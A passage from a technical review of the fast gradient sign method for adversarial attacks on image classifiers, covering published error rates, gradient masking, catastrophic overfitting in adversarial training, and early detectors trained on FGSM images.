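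Testing with FGSM overstates robustness even for fairly robust networks. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on adversarial images made with PGD, and it classified 56.1% of test images correctly under FGSM but only 45.8% under 20-step PGD.

### Error rates on ImageNet

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, measured the difference on ImageNet with Inception v3, a large convolutional network. They tested FGSM and BIM, and also two targeted attacks that push each image towards the class the network considers least likely, one in a single step and the other in many. The table gives the error rates of undefended networks, with ε on the 0-to-255 scale:

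| Attack | Clean images | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 23.2% | 59.3% | 61.0% | 62.1% | 63.3% |
| One step towards the least likely class | 21.6% | 69.2% | 72.8% | 72.8% | 70.5% |
| BIM | 21.7% | 68.6% | 71.9% | 73.6% | 74.1% |
| Many steps towards the least likely class | 21.7% | 76.7% | 94.5% | 98.2% | 99.3% |

The rows come from separate training runs, and the network in the FGSM row had trained for fewer steps, so differences of a point or two between rows mean little. The trends within each row are more informative. Making ε eight times larger raised the FGSM error by only four points. The single targeted step was less effective at ε = 16 than at ε = 8, while the iterative version of the same attack kept improving as ε grew, until it fooled the network almost every time.

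FGSM's errors were also milder. In a separate test at ε = 16 on 1,000 images, the true class was missing from the network's top five predictions for 46% of the FGSM images, 76% of the BIM images and 94% of the images from the iterative targeted attack.

The companion study on physical images extended the range to ε = 128, using all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. FGSM halved the network's accuracy at the smallest ε, and accuracy then stayed about the same up to ε = 32. It fell almost to zero by ε = 128, but at that size the noise hides the picture from people too, so these are no longer adversarial examples in the usual sense.

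### How one large step overshoots

The four-feature classifier from the earlier worked example had a score of 0.3 on the original and weights of (2, −1, 3, −2). To make its score curved, add ten times the square of each feature's change:

$$s(\delta) = 0.3 + 2\delta_1 - \delta_2 + 3\delta_3 - 2\delta_4 + 10\,(\delta_1^2+\delta_2^2+\delta_3^2+\delta_4^2)$$

The gradient at the original input is the same as before, so FGSM still changes the features by (−ε, +ε, −ε, +ε). The score becomes 0.3 − 8ε + 40ε², which is below zero only when ε is between 0.05 and 0.15.

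| ε | Score a linear model predicts | Score after FGSM | Score after many small steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | −0.02 | 0.044 | 0.044 |
| 0.10 | −0.50 | −0.10 | −0.125 |
| 0.20 | −1.30 | 0.30 | −0.15 |

At ε = 0.2, the single step moves the features past the point where the score is lowest, and the score returns to its starting value. BIM stops changing each feature when its gradient reaches zero, at changes of −0.1, +0.05, −0.15 and +0.1, and leaves the rest of the budget unused.

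A larger ε can never weaken the best possible attack, because every perturbation allowed at 0.1 is also allowed at 0.2. FGSM has no such guarantee because it always changes every pixel by the full ε, except where the result is clipped to the pixel range. *Exploring the Adversarial Robustness of CLIP for AI-generated Image Detection* (De Rosa, Guillaro and colleagues, 2024) notes that the single step is optimal only as ε approaches zero and may be far from optimal for stronger attacks.

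Overshooting doesn't always show in the overall success rate, because average accuracy can keep falling as ε grows even while some individual images return to the right class. On MNIST, FGSM usually succeeds more often as ε grows. *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks* (Galloway, Taylor and Moussa, 2017) reports that the accuracy of a small convolutional network under attack fell from 74% at ε = 0.1 to 39% at 0.2 and 22% at 0.3. The Inkawhich tutorial shows the same trend.

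### The smallest successful epsilon

In *Utilizing a Null Class to Restrict Decision Spaces*, Roos (2020) tested 30 MNIST networks on 1,000 digits each. Roos computed the signs of the gradient once for each digit, then searched for the smallest ε at which the network made a mistake, to within 0.001 on the 0-to-1 scale. The most common values were near 0.2, and more than 80% were below 0.4.

Roos then attacked the same kind of network at values of ε from 0 to 1. The error rate did not reach 100% even at ε = 1, because some digits that had crossed into a wrong class returned to the right one as ε increased. A set of adversarial examples made with FGSM at one fixed ε can therefore lack some digits because the step was too short and others because it was too long. Binary search for the smallest successful ε can also miss a success at a small value, because it is reliable only if an attack that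 works at one ε also works at every larger one. Increasing ε in steps from zero is slower but less likely to miss the smallest successful value.

The smallest successful perturbation moves an image only just across the decision boundary, and the networks often gave the wrong class a score of about 0.5. When Roos multiplied each ε by 1.5, the scores often reached 0.9 or more, though most of the digits were still easy to read. The choice between a minimal ε and a fixed one therefore also affects how confident the classifier is when it makes a mistake.

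### Setting an upper limit

ε should be small enough that the true label still applies. Kurakin and colleagues limited their further ImageNet experiments to an ε of 16 or below, because people see such changes as slight noise if they notice them at all. Mądry and colleagues pointed out that when pixels run from 0 to 1, an attacker who can change each one by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into the same uniform grey, which no classifier can label. Yet an earlier defence had reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, a result that mostly reflects the weakness of the test, which used only FGSM.

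Training works better with a range of ε values than with a single one. When Kurakin and colleagues trained classifiers at a single ε, they became robust only to that ε. The team got the best results by drawing a new ε for each training image from a normal distribution cut off at 0 and 16, which gives small perturbations more often than large ones.

### Transfer and printing

FGSM images can be more useful than BIM images when the attacker doesn't control the exact input or can't see the target's weights. Kurakin and colleagues generated attacks at ε = 16 against one Inception v3 network and tested the successful ones on three other networks. The FGSM images fooled those networks 47% to 58% of the time, compared with 33% to 46% for the BIM images and 9% to 13% for the iterative targeted images. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterative attacks fit one network's weights too closely.

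The gap depended partly on filtering out unsuccessful attacks. Across all attacked images, FGSM caused error rates of 45% to 53% on the other networks and BIM caused 42% to 51%.

In the physical-images study, the same researchers chose pictures that the network classified correctly before the attack and misclassified afterwards with a score of at least 0.8. They printed the attacked images, photographed the prints with a phone and classified the photographs. FGSM's coarse perturbations survived this process better than the more finely tuned ones from the iterative methods. At ε = 16, the network classified the photographs correctly for 5.1% of the FGSM images, 60.0% of the BIM images and 87.5% of the iterative targeted images.

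Single-step attacks don't always transfer better, though. Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, attacked five classifiers that tell real faces from faked ones. When they made the images against one architecture and tested them on another, four-step PGD succeeded 89.8% of the time and FGSM 56.5%. The reversal could be due to their two-class task, their PGD's random start, or its step size, which was four times Kurakin's.

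### Training classifiers on one-step attacks

In the 2014 experiments, training on FGSM images made an MNIST network much more robust to FGSM. Kurakin and colleagues tried the same with Inception v3 on ImageNet, replacing 16 of the 32 images in each batch with adversarial versions made in one step towards the least likely class. Accuracy against that attack at ε = 16 rose from 29.5% to 73.9%, close to the 77.6% on clean images.

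The training gave almost no protection against iterative attacks. Accuracy rose from 0.7% to 1.5% under the iterative targeted attack and fell from 25.9% to 23.2% under BIM. Training on random noise instead of attacked images did not help against FGSM either. At ε = 16, a network trained on noise with the same ±ε structure as FGSM classified 32.7% of FGSM images correctly, compared with 36.7% for a network without such training.

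### Label leaking

A network that Kurakin and colleagues trained on FGSM images correctly classified 88.7% of FGSM images at ε = 8 but only 76.6% of clean images. They called the cause "label leaking."

FGSM perturbs an image to raise the loss on its true label, so the perturbation can carry information about that label. Suppose a network gives "husky" and "wolf" similar scores for a photograph of a husky. An attacker who knows the true label adds a pattern that lowers the "husky" score. A network trained on many such patterns can learn that this one accompanies huskies and use it to classify the photograph.

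Kurakin and colleagues defined a label as leaked if the network correctly classifies an adversarial image made using the true label but misclassifies a version of the same image made without it. The accuracy gain disappeared when they trained and tested with the one-step attack that targets the least likely class, which doesn't use the true label. It also disappeared with iterative attacks, probably because their perturbations are more varied and harder to predict.

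The MNIST network from the 2014 experiments also leaked labels, but on only 79 of 10,000 test digits at the worst ε, 0.3. Nobody had noticed the leaking because the attack caused so many other errors.

Kurakin and colleagues recommended against testing robustness with attacks that use the true label. An attacker can use the network's own predicted label instead, which adds no outside information, but this substitution works less well for training. A network trained on FGSM images made with predicted labels correctly classified only 40.0% of ordinary FGSM images at ε = 16, little better than the 36.7% without any adversarial training. Training on images made by stepping towards a random class or the least likely class gave about 72%.

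### Gradient masking

Label leaking can't explain why the network trained on the least likely class remained so vulnerable to iterative attacks, because its training images were made without the true label. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) examined the same network and found a different fault. One-step training lowers the loss at the single point the attack reaches. The loss there can be low because the network is robust everywhere within ε, or because the loss surface curves near each image in a way that makes the gradient point in a harmless direction. The second case is a form of gradient masking, in which adversarial examples still exist but following the gradient no longer leads to them.

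Measurements by Tramèr and colleagues on Inception v3 supported this. The loss reached by one step averaged 19% of the loss reached by an iterative attack for the ordinary network, and 7% for the adversarially trained one. The cosine similarity between the two attacks' perturbations, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The gradient's average length rose from 0.10 to 0.17, so the gradient had not simply become too small to follow.

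They then attacked the trained network in ways that avoid its misleading gradient. The table gives error rates at ε = 16/256, all for one-step or two-step attacks towards the least likely class:

| Attack | Ordinary Inception v3 | Trained on one-step attacks |
|---|---|---|
| One step, using the network's own gradient | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| One step, made against Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Random half-step, then a gradient half-step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
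| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |

An attacker who had never seen the trained network's weights did better than one who used them to take a single gradient step. Taking a random step of ε/2 before the gradient step raised the network's error from 26.6% to 64.8%, though the total perturbation was no larger and the attack still computed only one gradient. This attack also beat one that took two gradient steps, which means a random direction was more useful for the first step than the network's gradient.

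The trained network was also a poor source of attacks on other networks. One-step images made against it caused a 31.1% error rate on Inception v4, compared with 39.2% for images made against the ordinary Inception v3. So the network had both adapted to the attacks in its training data and made them weaker.

Galloway and colleagues found gradient masking in networks that had no adversarial training and whose hidden-layer weights and activations could only be +1 or −1. The largest of these classified 78% of MNIST digits correctly under FGSM at ε = 0.3, compared with about 17% for an ordinary network of the same width. When they added a learned scaling factor to the ±1 network, its accuracy under the attack fell to 16%, so most of its apparent robustness had come from gradients that were hard to use.

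Tramèr and colleagues' remedy, ensemble adversarial training, includes adversarial images made against other networks with fixed weights. The network being trained can't weaken those attacks by distorting its own loss. They tested Inception v3 with attacks made against networks outside the training ensemble. The worst error rate was 51.2% without adversarial training, 40.8% with ordinary one-step adversarial training, and about 34% with ensemble training. Ensemble training also raised the error rate on clean images by about two percentage points. It did not protect the networks against iterative attacks that used their own gradients, so it is a defence against attackers who cannot see the weights.

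### Catastrophic overfitting

Mądry and colleagues found that FGSM training worked at small values of ε, where the loss is often linear enough for one step to find nearly the same examples as PGD. At large values, the trained networks had no robustness to PGD. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, showed that a network can gain some robustness at first and then lose it within one pass through the data (an epoch), a failure they called catastrophic overfitting.

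They also found that a small change could prevent it. Instead of starting the FGSM step from the original image, they started from a random point within ε of it and clipped the result. They trained CIFAR-10 networks for ε = 8/255 and tested them with 50 steps of PGD from ten random starts:

| Training attack | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original | 85.18% | 0.00% |
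| FGSM from the original, stopped before the collapse | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| Random start, step of 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random start, step of 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random start, step of 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% |

The first network in the table has no robustness to PGD, yet it classifies clean images better than the PGD-trained one, so measuring clean accuracy would not reveal this weakness.

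Wong and colleagues' single-step training with a random start took 12 minutes, compared with 69 for their PGD training, but was about five points less robust. They described the method as being as effective as PGD training, and it did match the 45.80% that Mądry and colleagues had published. Their own PGD training is the fairer comparison, because it used the same modern speed-ups, and it reached 50.69%.

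In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on FGSM images from CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. At around epoch 23, its accuracy under PGD collapsed from 40.1% to 0.0%, while its accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. With FGSM as the only test, the network would have seemed suddenly twice as robust.

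Before the collapse, the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% above the loss under FGSM, so the single step was nearly as effective as PGD. To find out what changed, Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared the gradient at each image with the gradient at a random point within ε of it. If the loss is linear in that region, the two gradients point the same way and their cosine similarity is 1. The similarity dropped sharply at the moment of collapse. Tramèr and colleagues had found the same fault earlier, but here it appeared within a single epoch.

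Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the collapse in a network with one convolutional layer and a few filters, so it doesn't require a deep network. In an extreme case, a single filter was enough to make the loss strongly curved around the images.

### Explanations and remedies

Wong and colleagues thought the random start helped by making the training attacks more varied, because without it every perturbation lies at a corner of the permitted box. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training with PGD but moving each finished perturbation to a corner. The network reached 50.64% accuracy under attack, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so variety was not essential.

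Their own explanation was that a random start makes the perturbation shorter, because some features start on the opposite side of their original value from the step's direction and don't reach the edge of the allowed range. With Wong's recommended step of 10/255, the perturbation has about the same L2 length as a plain FGSM step of 7/255, and the linear approximation is more accurate over shorter steps. When they trained with a plain step of 7/255 and stopped early, accuracy under PGD was 45.35%, compared with 45.60% for the random start and 36.35% for the full step of 8/255.

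*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) argues that a random start helps a network recover from collapse, because it sometimes finds the right direction even after the gradient has become misleading. In the paper's experiments, a network trained on plain FGSM stayed robust despite several collapses when it switched to PGD for a few batches each time a collapse began. This account is compatible with the earlier one, which concerns how the collapse begins.

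The random start is only a partial solution. It fails at larger perturbations. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that it raised the largest workable perturbation from 6/255 to 9/255, but that accuracy under PGD was zero at 10/255. It also fails with longer training. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), it postponed the collapse from about epoch 20 to about epoch 70.

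Stronger remedies target the curvature directly. Andriushchenko and Flammarion added a penalty, GradAlign, that grows when the gradients at an image and at a nearby random point differ. It prevented the collapse even at large ε and brought the results of FGSM training close to those of ten-step PGD training. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) compared the network's outputs at the two points instead of its gradients, which halved the training time and gave better results. It then showed that adding noise to the image before the FGSM step was enough, without any comparison. Based on its tests, the paper attributed the benefit to a more nearly linear loss rather than to the extra variety in the data.

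*Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) reviews these methods along with later ones. One of them, N-FGSM, skips the final clipping and deliberately uses larger perturbations, yet it also avoids the collapse. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that random starts work mainly by shortening the step. Another, FGSM-MEP, starts each attack from perturbations saved in earlier epochs. According to the review, none of the existing methods adequately explains the mechanism. Strong curvature near the training images is the best-supported part of the explanation, since it appears when the collapse happens and preventing it prevents the collapse. It is less clear why training produces this curvature so suddenly.

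### The 2026 deepfake benchmark

Serrano and colleagues' benchmark shows how specific the protection from FGSM training can be. This report classes their five "deepfake detectors" as protected classifiers because they tell real faces from fake ones, not clean images from attacked ones. They trained the classifiers on FaceForensics++, a collection of real and manipulated face videos, and limited all attacks to ε = 9/255. Besides FGSM and PGD, they used FPBA, an attack designed for this task that also disturbs an image's frequency patterns.

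Before any adversarial training, FGSM succeeded 71.7% of the time and PGD 99.6%. Serrano and colleagues then retrained each classifier from scratch on 80% clean and 20% attacked images, pairing each attacked image with its original. The table gives the attack success rates after retraining on FGSM images:

| Classifier | FGSM | PGD | FPBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 0.05% | 53.8% | 35.9% |
| UCF | 0.3% | 51.8% | 41.8% |
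| SPSL | 0.2% | 67.6% | 68.5% |
| SRM | 1.4% | 7.9% | 45.9% |
| RECCE | 0.05% | 72.0% | 24.9% |

PGD's greater strength does not fully explain the gap. After the classifiers were retrained on PGD images, PGD succeeded at most 0.3% of the time, but FGSM still succeeded 7% to 43% of the time. If the classifiers had become robust to every perturbation in the permitted box, FGSM would have failed as well. Serrano and colleagues concluded that the classifiers learn the traces of one attack and do not transfer that knowledge to others.

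Serrano and colleagues made all the test images against the original classifiers, not the retrained ones. An attacker with access to the new weights would recompute the gradient and probably succeed more often than in these tests, with FGSM as well as PGD. For the same reason, the benchmark does not test for catastrophic overfitting. Serrano and colleagues write that they observed none, but they base this on how well the classifiers ranked clean images, and the CIFAR-10 results show that a collapsed network can do very well on clean images.

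Training on both FGSM and FPBA reduced PGD's average success rate to 29.7%, from about 51% with FGSM alone. Training on all three attacks kept each one's success rate at or below 7.3%, but in that case the classifiers had already seen every type of attack in the test.

The benefits did not carry over to new data. On Celeb-DF-V2, a second collection of faces, FGSM training made the classifiers easier to attack. The average success rate of the three attacks was 66% after the training, compared with 53% against an unmodified classifier of the same architecture.

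### FGSM images as training data for detectors

Training a detector on FGSM images usually avoids gradient masking and catastrophic overfitting. In adversarial training, the network that learns from the attacks also supplies the gradient for making them, so it can lower its loss by weakening the attacks. A developer building a detector for a finished classifier normally makes the FGSM images first and leaves the classifier unchanged, so the detector can't influence the images, just as a network in ensemble adversarial training can't influence the images taken from other networks. Both problems can return if the developer makes new attacks against the detector while it is learning.

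FGSM can also fall short when the protected classifier was trained on one-step attacks. It may then produce few successful examples, and these may differ from those a better attack would find. Adding a random half-step can test for this with little extra compute. It raised the error rate of the ordinary Inception v3 by about 10 percentage points and that of a version with masked gradients by 38, so a very large increase suggests that the classifier's gradients are misleading.

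Label leaking in the strict sense is not a concern for matched pairs, because the classifier was right about every original and so FGSM adds no information about the true label that the classifier lacked. But Kurakin and colleagues believed the leak occurred because one step changes an image in a simple, predictable way that a network could recognise. That still matters for a detector, whose whole task is to recognise the perturbation. FGSM moves every feature by exactly ε unless clipping reduces the change, whereas BIM and PGD can change a feature by any amount between −ε and ε. A detector trained only on FGSM attacks could score well by learning the pattern of equal-sized changes, and it might then miss attacks without that pattern.

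Pairing does not remove this shortcut, because only one image in each pair has the texture. Varying ε weakens it somewhat, since the detector can no longer rely on one fixed size of change, but the changes within each image are still equal in size. Kurakin's experience with classifiers suggests that a single ε would make a detector too specific in any case.

Iterative attacks are therefore necessary, at least in the test set, and they do not take long to generate. If each BIM step takes about as long as one FGSM attack did in Xu and colleagues' measurements, 20 steps on each of 10,000 photographs would take a little over an hour.

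## The first detectors trained on FGSM images, 2017

Between February and April 2017, three research groups published detectors trained on FGSM images. All three labelled an image "adversarial" if the attack had altered it, whether or not the protected classifier misclassified it. One group attached the detector to a middle layer of the classifier, another added an "adversarial" class to the classifier itself, and the third used a separate network.

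### A detector on a middle layer

Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, attached a small detector to a finished image classifier. The detector doesn't receive the picture itself. Its input is the output of one of the classifier's middle layers, a stack of grids called feature maps that record where in the picture various patterns occur. From these it calculates the probability that the input is adversarial. The team, at the Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence, built it in four steps:

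1. Train the classifier on clean images as usual.
2. Attack every training image once, always with the same method.
3. Label the originals 0 and the altered versions 1.
4. Freeze the classifier's weights and train only the detector, using cross-entropy loss.

The main experiments used CIFAR-10 and a 32-layer residual network (ResNet) with 91.3% accuracy on clean test images. The team trained the detector on 45,000 original images and an altered version of each. They used four attacks: FGSM; ten-step BIM; a variant of BIM that limits the L2 norm; and DeepFool, which repeatedly moves an image towards the nearest estimated decision boundary and stops once the label changes. For FGSM and ordinary BIM, ε ranged from 1 to 4 on the 0-to-255 scale.

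Every picture appears once under each label, so knowing what a picture shows doesn't help the detector, and giving the same answer every time scores only 50%. But this design doesn't separate successful attacks from failed ones. Suppose an attack reduces the classifier's accuracy to 30% on 10,000 test images. The 3,000 altered images that the classifier still gets right are failed attacks, but they count as adversarial. Of the 7,000 it gets wrong, up to 870 may come from originals it was already misclassifying. The number of successful adversarial examples is therefore between 6,130 and 7,000.

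Metzen and colleagues reported "detectability," the detector's accuracy on all the original test images and their altered versions together. Detectability was above 80% for every attack that lowered the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and above 90% for every attack that lowered it below 10%. Raising ε generally made an attack both more damaging and easier to detect. Judged on damage and detectability together, FGSM was the weakest attack and DeepFool the strongest, with BIM in between.

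Detectability doesn't show the false-positive rate. A score of 90% could mean that the detector flags 10% of clean images and misses 10% of altered ones, or that it flags no clean images and misses 20% of altered ones. Only the second would be usable where most inputs are harmless.

The team also compared five places to attach the detector, from the raw pixels to the end of the last group of residual blocks. FGSM and BIM were easiest to detect after the first group, where the network has extracted some more abstract features but the feature maps still have the full 32 by 32 resolution. The maps shrink to 16 by 16 after the next group and 8 by 8 after the last. A pattern of changes to individual pixels would be harder to recover at those sizes, which may be why the deeper positions worked less well for these two attacks. DeepFool was easiest to detect at the deepest position, so its perturbations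 may leave a different kind of trace.

The team then tested larger images from ten randomly chosen ImageNet classes, with 10,000 images for training and 500 for testing, and used VGG16, a standard network, as the classifier. Detectability was at least 85% in every case except one. The exception was the detector trained on L2 BIM at the smallest budget, an L2 norm of 400 on the 0-to-255 scale, which did no better than chance. A detector trained on the same attack with a budget of 1,200 scored 78% on the images with the smaller budget, so the perturbations were detectable and the first detector's training had failed. A developer whose detector does no better than chance should therefore try training on larger perturbations before concluding that an attack is undetectable.

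### An extra class in the classifier

In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) added an "outlier" class to the classifier so that it could detect adversarial examples itself. For MNIST, this was an eleventh class beside the ten digits. They attacked an ordinary network to produce adversarial versions of the training digits, then trained a new network on batches that were two-thirds clean digits with their usual labels and one-third adversarial digits labelled as outliers.

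The network can then flag an attacked digit, classify it correctly or classify it incorrectly, and the attack succeeds only in the last case. The table shows attacks made against the new networks themselves, with ε on the 0-to-1 scale. The FGSM rows are for a network trained on FGSM images at ε = 0.275. The JSMA row is for a network trained on images made with the Jacobian-based saliency map approach, which changes a small number of carefully chosen pixels.

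| Attack | Flagged | Right digit | Wrong digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.2 | 99.78% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.3 | 99.93% | 0.01% | 0.06% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.4 | 99.99% | 0% | 0.01% |
| JSMA, up to 80 pixels | 83.76% | 0.02% | 16.22% |

The FGSM attack in this test was a weak attempt to escape detection because it was untargeted and could push a digit into the outlier class. The researchers aimed the JSMA attack at the most likely of the ordinary digit classes, and it succeeded far more often than FGSM.

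In another test, Grosse and colleagues made FGSM images at ε = 0.1 against a separate ordinary network and gave them to the network with the outlier class, which had been trained on both FGSM and JSMA images. It flagged 55.7% of them, classified 42.7% correctly and misclassified 1.6%. Most of the images it failed to flag therefore did no harm, which is not clear from the low detection rate alone. The three outcomes don't show how many of the flagged images would have fooled an ordinary classifier, because the network gives those images no digit label.

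A drawback of the design is that the developer has to retrain the classifier. Accuracy on clean MNIST digits fell from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%, and the network wrongly flagged about 0.5% of them.

Training with the outlier class also failed on a task that should have been easy. DREBIN is a collection of Android apps described by binary features, such as whether an app makes a particular system call. FGSM adds fractions to these features, so a simple check for values other than 0 and 1 would catch every attack. Yet FGSM misled the original network about 92% of the time, and the training brought no improvement. Against JSMA, the training only raised the average number of features the attacker had to change, from 2.3 to 5.8.

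### A separate network

Gong, Wang and Ku (2017), in *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins*, kept the detector completely separate. They trained a classifier, made an FGSM version of every training image, and trained a second network to tell the two sets apart from the pixels alone. A developer can add such a detector in front of any classifier without modifying it. They tested it on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of house-number digits cropped from street photographs:

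| Images | Classifier accuracy, clean | Classifier accuracy, attacked | Clean images passed | Attacked images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1% | 2.1% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 82.8% | 15.0% | 99% | 100% |
| SVHN | 93.8% | 24.5% | 100% | 100% |

The classifier still classified almost a quarter of the attacked SVHN images correctly, and the detector flagged practically all of those too. The detector had therefore learned to recognise the perturbation whether or not it fooled the classifier, because its training images were labelled that way.

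These near-perfect scores did not hold up well in later tests. Carlini and Wagner rebuilt several detectors and, according to Wiyatno and colleagues, found that this one had a high false-positive rate on CIFAR-10. They also found that the Bosch detector needed extensive tuning, although its developers had described training as stable without it.

### Transfer across epsilon

Both the Bosch team and Gong's group tested detectors on perturbations of a different size from those in the training data. On CIFAR-10, the Bosch detectors trained with a small ε worked reasonably well on larger perturbations, but those trained with a large ε did poorly on smaller ones. The ImageNet results were similar, except for the L2 BIM detector.

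Gong and colleagues found a much sharper cutoff. They trained a CIFAR-10 detector on FGSM images at ε = 0.03, apparently on the 0-to-1 scale, and then varied ε in the test:

| ε in the test | Attacked images flagged |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 100% |
| 0.03 | 99.97% |
| 0.01 | 0.30% |

The detector passed 99.96% of clean images throughout. Gong and colleagues noted that their detectors always caught either nearly all or nearly none of the attacked images in a set.

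A simple model accounts for the asymmetry. Suppose the detector measures the strength of the FGSM pattern in an image. Its training data contain only two strengths, 0 and 0.03, so any threshold between them separates the two classes. If the threshold is at the midpoint, 0.015, the detector will flag every larger perturbation and miss every smaller one, including those at 0.01. Training at a smaller ε lowers the threshold, but the pattern is then fainter and harder to learn.

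The missed attacks can still lower a classifier's accuracy. An ε of 0.01 is about two and a half steps on the 8-bit scale. In the Bosch experiments, an iterative attack with its perturbation limited to one such step reduced a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy to below 30%.

A developer should therefore include the smallest perturbations that can fool the classifier, as well as those of a typical size. But FGSM fails more often at small ε, so including small perturbations in an unfiltered set increases the share of images labelled adversarial that the classifier gets right.

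### Transfer to other attacks

Metzen and colleagues also tested each ImageNet detector on the attacks it was not trained on. In the table, the rows are the training attacks, the columns are the test attacks, and the values are detectability, where 0.50 is chance.

| Trained on | FGSM | BIM, L∞ | BIM, L2 | DeepFool, L2 | DeepFool, L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
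| BIM, L∞ | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| BIM, L2 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| DeepFool, L2 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| DeepFool, L∞ | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.91 |

The FGSM detector did almost as well on L∞ BIM as on FGSM itself, but poorly on the two L2 attacks. Detectability fell from 0.89 on FGSM to 0.61 on L2 DeepFool. Half of each test set consists of the same original images, on which the detector makes the same errors every time, so the whole drop comes from the altered half. The share of attacks caught therefore fell by twice as much, 56 percentage points. The detector caught at least 78% of the FGSM images but at most 44% of the L2 DeepFool images.

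L∞ DeepFool was the best training attack for general use. The detector trained on it matched the FGSM detector on FGSM images and scored at least 0.81 on every other attack. With only 500 original test images, differences of one or two points mean little, but the gaps in the FGSM row are much larger.

This table is not a safe basis for general rules, because the CIFAR-10 results were different. On CIFAR-10, detectors trained on BIM worked on FGSM but not the other way round, and detectors trained on DeepFool transferred badly. The L2 and L∞ versions of BIM were also close enough for a detector trained on one to recognise the other, whereas on ImageNet the L2 detector scored only 0.61 on L∞ BIM.

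JSMA images were harder for FGSM-trained detectors to catch because JSMA leaves most pixels unchanged. Grosse and colleagues' FGSM-trained network flagged only 9.6% of JSMA digits and misclassified the rest, but their JSMA-trained network flagged 96.6% of FGSM digits at ε = 0.275. Gong and colleagues found that detectors trained on either attack failed to detect the other.

The two results may differ because Grosse computed the FGSM images from the gradients of the network with the outlier class, so the attack itself could push them into that class. Gong used a classifier that had no such class. When trained on a mixture of both attacks, Gong's detector reached over 99% accuracy on each. Later studies have tried many more combinations.

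All these attacks targeted only the classifier. Metzen and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack on CIFAR-10 that also targeted the detector. It reduced their ordinary detector's accuracy to near chance while keeping the classifier's accuracy below 30%. After they retrained the detector on adaptive attacks, its accuracy was above 70% at every setting they tried.

This test counted only the altered images that the classifier got wrong, because an attacker trying only to evade the detector could otherwise "succeed" by leaving the image unchanged. The 70% figure therefore isn't directly comparable with the earlier 80% and 90%, which included failed attacks.

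### Why detectors can learn invisible changes

A detector network can reliably recognise changes that people can't see, even though the same changes easily mislead another network. To explain this, Metzen and colleagues built on Tanay and Griffin's idea that real images lie on a nearly flat sheet, and that an attack moves an image off the sheet and across a tilted class boundary. A detector could learn what the sheet looks like and flag inputs that have left it in the direction of a nearby boundary.

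A detector can learn to recognize an attack's images only if the attack generates perturbations in a regular way. Many different perturbations of an image can fool a network, and an attack that produced them unpredictably would be hard to learn from examples. Earlier research had found "universal" perturbations, each of which fools a network on many images, which suggested some regularity. But many of these universal perturbations had little in common. Metzen and colleagues took the success of their detectors as evidence that the attacks they tested are regular enough to learn. They expected a detector to transfer between two attacks if both generate perturbations consistently.

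Grosse and colleagues reasoned that adversarial examples must follow a different distribution from the training data, because otherwise the classifier would get them right. They checked this with a statistical test that estimates whether two batches of images come from the same source. With a batch of 50 FGSM digits at ε = 0.275, the test distinguished them from clean digits in all 200 trials.

However, harmless changes such as blurring can also produce a difference in distribution. The test relies on a distance between sets of images, which was 0.105 for two sets of clean digits, 0.603 for FGSM digits, and 1.021 for clean digits blurred with an ordinary filter.

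### FGSM as hidden writing

A more concrete explanation comes from steganalysis, the detection of messages hidden in files. Steganography often hides a message in a photograph by changing pixel values by a step or so, too little for anyone to see. Steganalysts look for how this disturbs the relations between neighbouring pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues had already described adversarial examples as a kind of "accidental steganography." Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2018) started from that remark in *Detection based Defense against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of View*.

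FGSM disturbs these relations in a regular way, because it moves every pixel up or down by ε. The difference between two neighbours therefore either stays the same or changes by 2ε. Take four neighbouring pixels in a smooth patch of sky, with values 120, 120, 121 and 121. The differences between them are 0, 1 and 0. If FGSM at ε = 2 applies the signs +, −, −, +, the values become 122, 118, 119 and 123, and the differences become −4, 1 and 4. A single jump of 4 could also come from an edge or noise in a real photograph. But a 224 by 224 pixel photograph has about 50,000 positions, and thousands of extra jumps in smooth areas measurably change its statistics.

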